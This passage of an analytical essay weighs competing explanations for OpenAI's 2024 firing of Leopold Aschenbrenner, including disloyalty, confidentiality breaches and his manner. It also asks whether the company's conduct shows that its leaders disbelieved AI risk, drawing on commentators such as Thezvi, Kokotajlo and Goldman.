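The best evidence for the disloyalty explanation is the questions the lawyer reportedly asked, since an investigator interested only in a document would have little reason to ask whether a whole team was loyal. The departures of employees who did not sign the employees' letter are weaker evidence. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the two most senior people who refused to sign were Leike and "Andrej", presumably the researcher Andrej Karpathy, and that both had since left. Thezvi thought it looked like retaliation if a large share of those who had not signed were gone within six months, but he allowed that they might have left because they disliked the company's direction.

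Departures were common among safety staff. Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* Kokotajlo's estimate that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of AGI were still there that August. Kokotajlo said the departures had "not been like a coordinated thing" and thought people were "individually giving up". People who distrusted Altman enough not to sign would probably have given up sooner than others, whether or not anyone was pushing them out.

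Kokotajlo did say that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, seemed to have been "consolidating power" since the board crisis, and that people focused on AGI safety were being "increasingly marginalized". He admitted that he had no access to what went on behind the scenes. His impression is consistent with managers being glad to see such people go, but it doesn't show that they looked for grounds to fire them. Leike had not signed either, and he remained head of alignment until he resigned in May 2024.

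Izmailov's dismissal is easier to explain by secrecy than by the memo, because no one has suggested that he wrote to the board about security. Disloyalty could also explain it, since he had spent time on the safety team, but there is no public evidence about what he did during the crisis.

The confidentiality and disloyalty explanations could also both be true. In a comment that thezvi reproduced, Beth Barnes, who worked at OpenAI and later at the evaluator METR, listed informal powers that AI companies have over people who might criticise them. One was being "stricter about enforcing confidentiality policies with you". She was writing about AI companies in general and did not mention Aschenbrenner. But if she is right, he could have broken a real confidentiality rule, and OpenAI could still have chosen to act on the breach because of who he was.

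The personal explanation has good testimony behind it, including from Aschenbrenner himself and the colleagues who described his manner to Goldman, but it explains the timing poorly. He seems to have been blunt throughout his time at the company, which promoted him and then fired him a few months later.

His manner is also hard to separate from his message. If colleagues found him tiresome because he kept bringing up security, their dislike of him was partly impatience with his warnings. A more tactful person might have made the same points without a reprimand, but might also have stopped when managers told him that security was already the top priority.

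Combining explanations can account for nearly every fact, but the combined account starts out less probable than any of its parts because each added motive must also be true. The combination that needs the fewest assumptions is that executives had Aschenbrenner warned for bypassing them, and that a search for leaks months later found something minor in his files, when he already had a warning and had made himself unpopular. This only partly explains the lawyer's questions about loyalty, but it does not require OpenAI's leaders to have had any particular opinion about Chinese espionage.

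### Whether "leadership" was one mind

Aschenbrenner mostly said "they" or "leadership", and all five explanations are worded the same way. But he describes at least six people or groups who behaved differently from one another. Some leaders praised the memo. Directors pressed the executives about it, which the executives resented. An HR employee called his worry about state theft racist. Somebody promoted him, with Sutskever's support, and a lawyer later asked about his loyalty.

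The "threat dismissed" explanation is therefore probably wrong about the directors, who would hardly have pressed executives about a danger they thought imaginary. It may be right about the HR employee, but an HR employee is not a security specialist, and a remark in a disciplinary conversation is poor evidence of what Altman or his deputies thought about espionage. The lawyer may have been asking questions for executives who wanted to know about loyalty, or may have expected a dispute and been collecting whatever might be useful.

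The month in which the memo reached the board is unknown, but it matters here. If Aschenbrenner sent the memo before 17 November 2023, most of the directors who could have received it had left the board by April 2024. He would have lost the people best placed to object to his dismissal, without anyone planning it. If he sent it later, the directors who pressed the executives belonged to the board that had just reinstated Altman, so even a board on good terms with Altman took the warning seriously.

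Different motives could also have produced the same decision. An executive who wanted Aschenbrenner gone because of the board crisis and a security officer who sincerely objected to the brainstorming document would both have supported firing him, even without knowing each other's reasons.

### What commentators concluded

Thezvi reached the harshest conclusion of those who wrote about the case in June 2024. He acknowledged that one could describe Aschenbrenner's offence as going outside the chain of command, but wrote that one could also call the outcome "fired for whistleblowing under false pretenses" and retaliation for insufficient loyalty to Altman. He thought OpenAI had gone on a "fishing expedition" through Aschenbrenner's files, and that if the brainstorming document was the worst it could find, Aschenbrenner had been more careful than the typical employee of an AI company.

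That last argument is good if its premise is true. But OpenAI may have found more than it cited to Aschenbrenner, and the public knows what it cited only from him. Thezvi qualified nearly every judgement with "if Leopold's statements are true" because he had heard only one side. He also gave some weight to OpenAI's failure to deny the story, but that evidence weakened a month later when Bourgeois denied part of it.

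Transformer put a similar view more mildly, writing that, on Aschenbrenner's account, OpenAI seemed to have been "looking for a reason to fire him". Both writers relied on the same interview, so their agreement should not count as separate confirmation. The Information's April report, published before the interview, mentioned both Aschenbrenner's alliance with Sutskever and Altman's return to the board. Those details suggest the disloyalty explanation, though the report did not assert it.

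Sceptics have written much less about the dismissal. The former colleagues who criticised Aschenbrenner to Goldman mostly objected to what he did afterwards. One former OpenAI researcher said his talent was for telling powerful people a story that suited the moment, and that his warnings about lax security were part of that story. The researcher called the timing "perfect", whether or not Aschenbrenner had the details right. This description fits the 2023 memo poorly, though it may be fair to the essays of June 2024. In the memo, he told powerful people at OpenAI something that some of them evidently did not want to hear.

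### From conduct to belief

Some critics of AI companies conclude from this kind of conduct that OpenAI's leaders never believed their own statements that AI could be extremely dangerous. These critics argue that leaders who believed this would have secured their models accordingly and thanked an employee who found the security inadequate, and that OpenAI's leaders did neither.

A 2024 New York Magazine article made this argument in general terms, without relying on Aschenbrenner's case. It noted that AI executives had stopped talking about the end of the world and started selling business software. If they had ever believed their warnings, it said, they were "certainly not acting like it", and it concluded that "the apocalypse was just another pitch". Thezvi quoted the article and disagreed. He doubted that telling people your product may kill them is good marketing, and he thought Altman's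 earlier remarks had shown real understanding and had done Altman some harm. He added that a claim made to sell something can still be true, so proving that the executives were cynical would not show that AI is safe.

Weak security is evidence of disbelief only if it is much rarer among companies whose leaders believe in the danger, and it does not seem to be. Thezvi thought Anthropic still took the problem seriously, yet the security reviews that the Financial Times described rated it about the same as OpenAI. Both companies face competitors who will gain if they slow down. Punishing an employee for a warning is not much better evidence, since a manager can be frightened of AI and still resent a subordinate who complains to the board.

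Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI really believed it was building AGI and that this "isn't just a marketing claim". As evidence, he mentioned a report that Altman was trying to raise $7 trillion for chips, which made sense only for someone who believed in AGI. He objected to the "cognitive dissonance" of believing in AGI without accepting what followed from it. His example shows that Altman expected AI to be powerful, but Altman could have expected that and still thought the dangers were small.

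Gideon Futerman, who organised protests against OpenAI, recalled Altman saying he would expect humanity to go extinct if the systems OpenAI wanted to build were aligned only as well as GPT-4. According to Futerman, Altman then alluded to future work, apparently superalignment, that would make it reasonable to continue. The remark is hard to dismiss as a pitch because Altman was not selling anything to a protester. But Altman may still have been telling a worried Futerman what he wanted to hear, which is how thezvi interpreted Altman's agreement with Kokotajlo.

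OpenAI's failure to provide the computing power it promised for superalignment seems to be better evidence that it didn't believe in the danger, because keeping the promise would have been expensive. But Aschenbrenner's explanation suggests that it did. He told Patel that OpenAI had made the promise because it recognised that something would always seem more urgent than long-term safety research, and then something always did. It would have been odd to make such a promise without seeing any danger, and people can see a danger clearly and still put off dealing with it.

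Kokotajlo suggested another possibility to Goldman. Incentives and majority opinion shape what people inside a company regard as reasonable, he said, so AI companies naturally conclude that it is good for humanity if they win the race. In this explanation, the leaders are neither cynical nor weak-willed. Someone who sincerely holds that view, and who fears what a less careful company would do with AGI, may see a security measure that slows research as a danger in itself. A strong belief in AI's risks could therefore make an executive less willing to adopt such measures.

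Former colleagues have applied the same reasoning to Aschenbrenner, who warned that AI could be catastrophic and then set up a fund to profit from its growth. One former OpenAI researcher told Goldman that either he no longer thought the existential risk was a big deal "or he is arguably being disingenuous". Sholto Douglas, a friend who works at Anthropic, thought the fund was a way for him to gain a credible voice in finance by staking his own money on his predictions. If Douglas's explanation is plausible, OpenAI's leaders could also have believed in the danger while behaving as they did.
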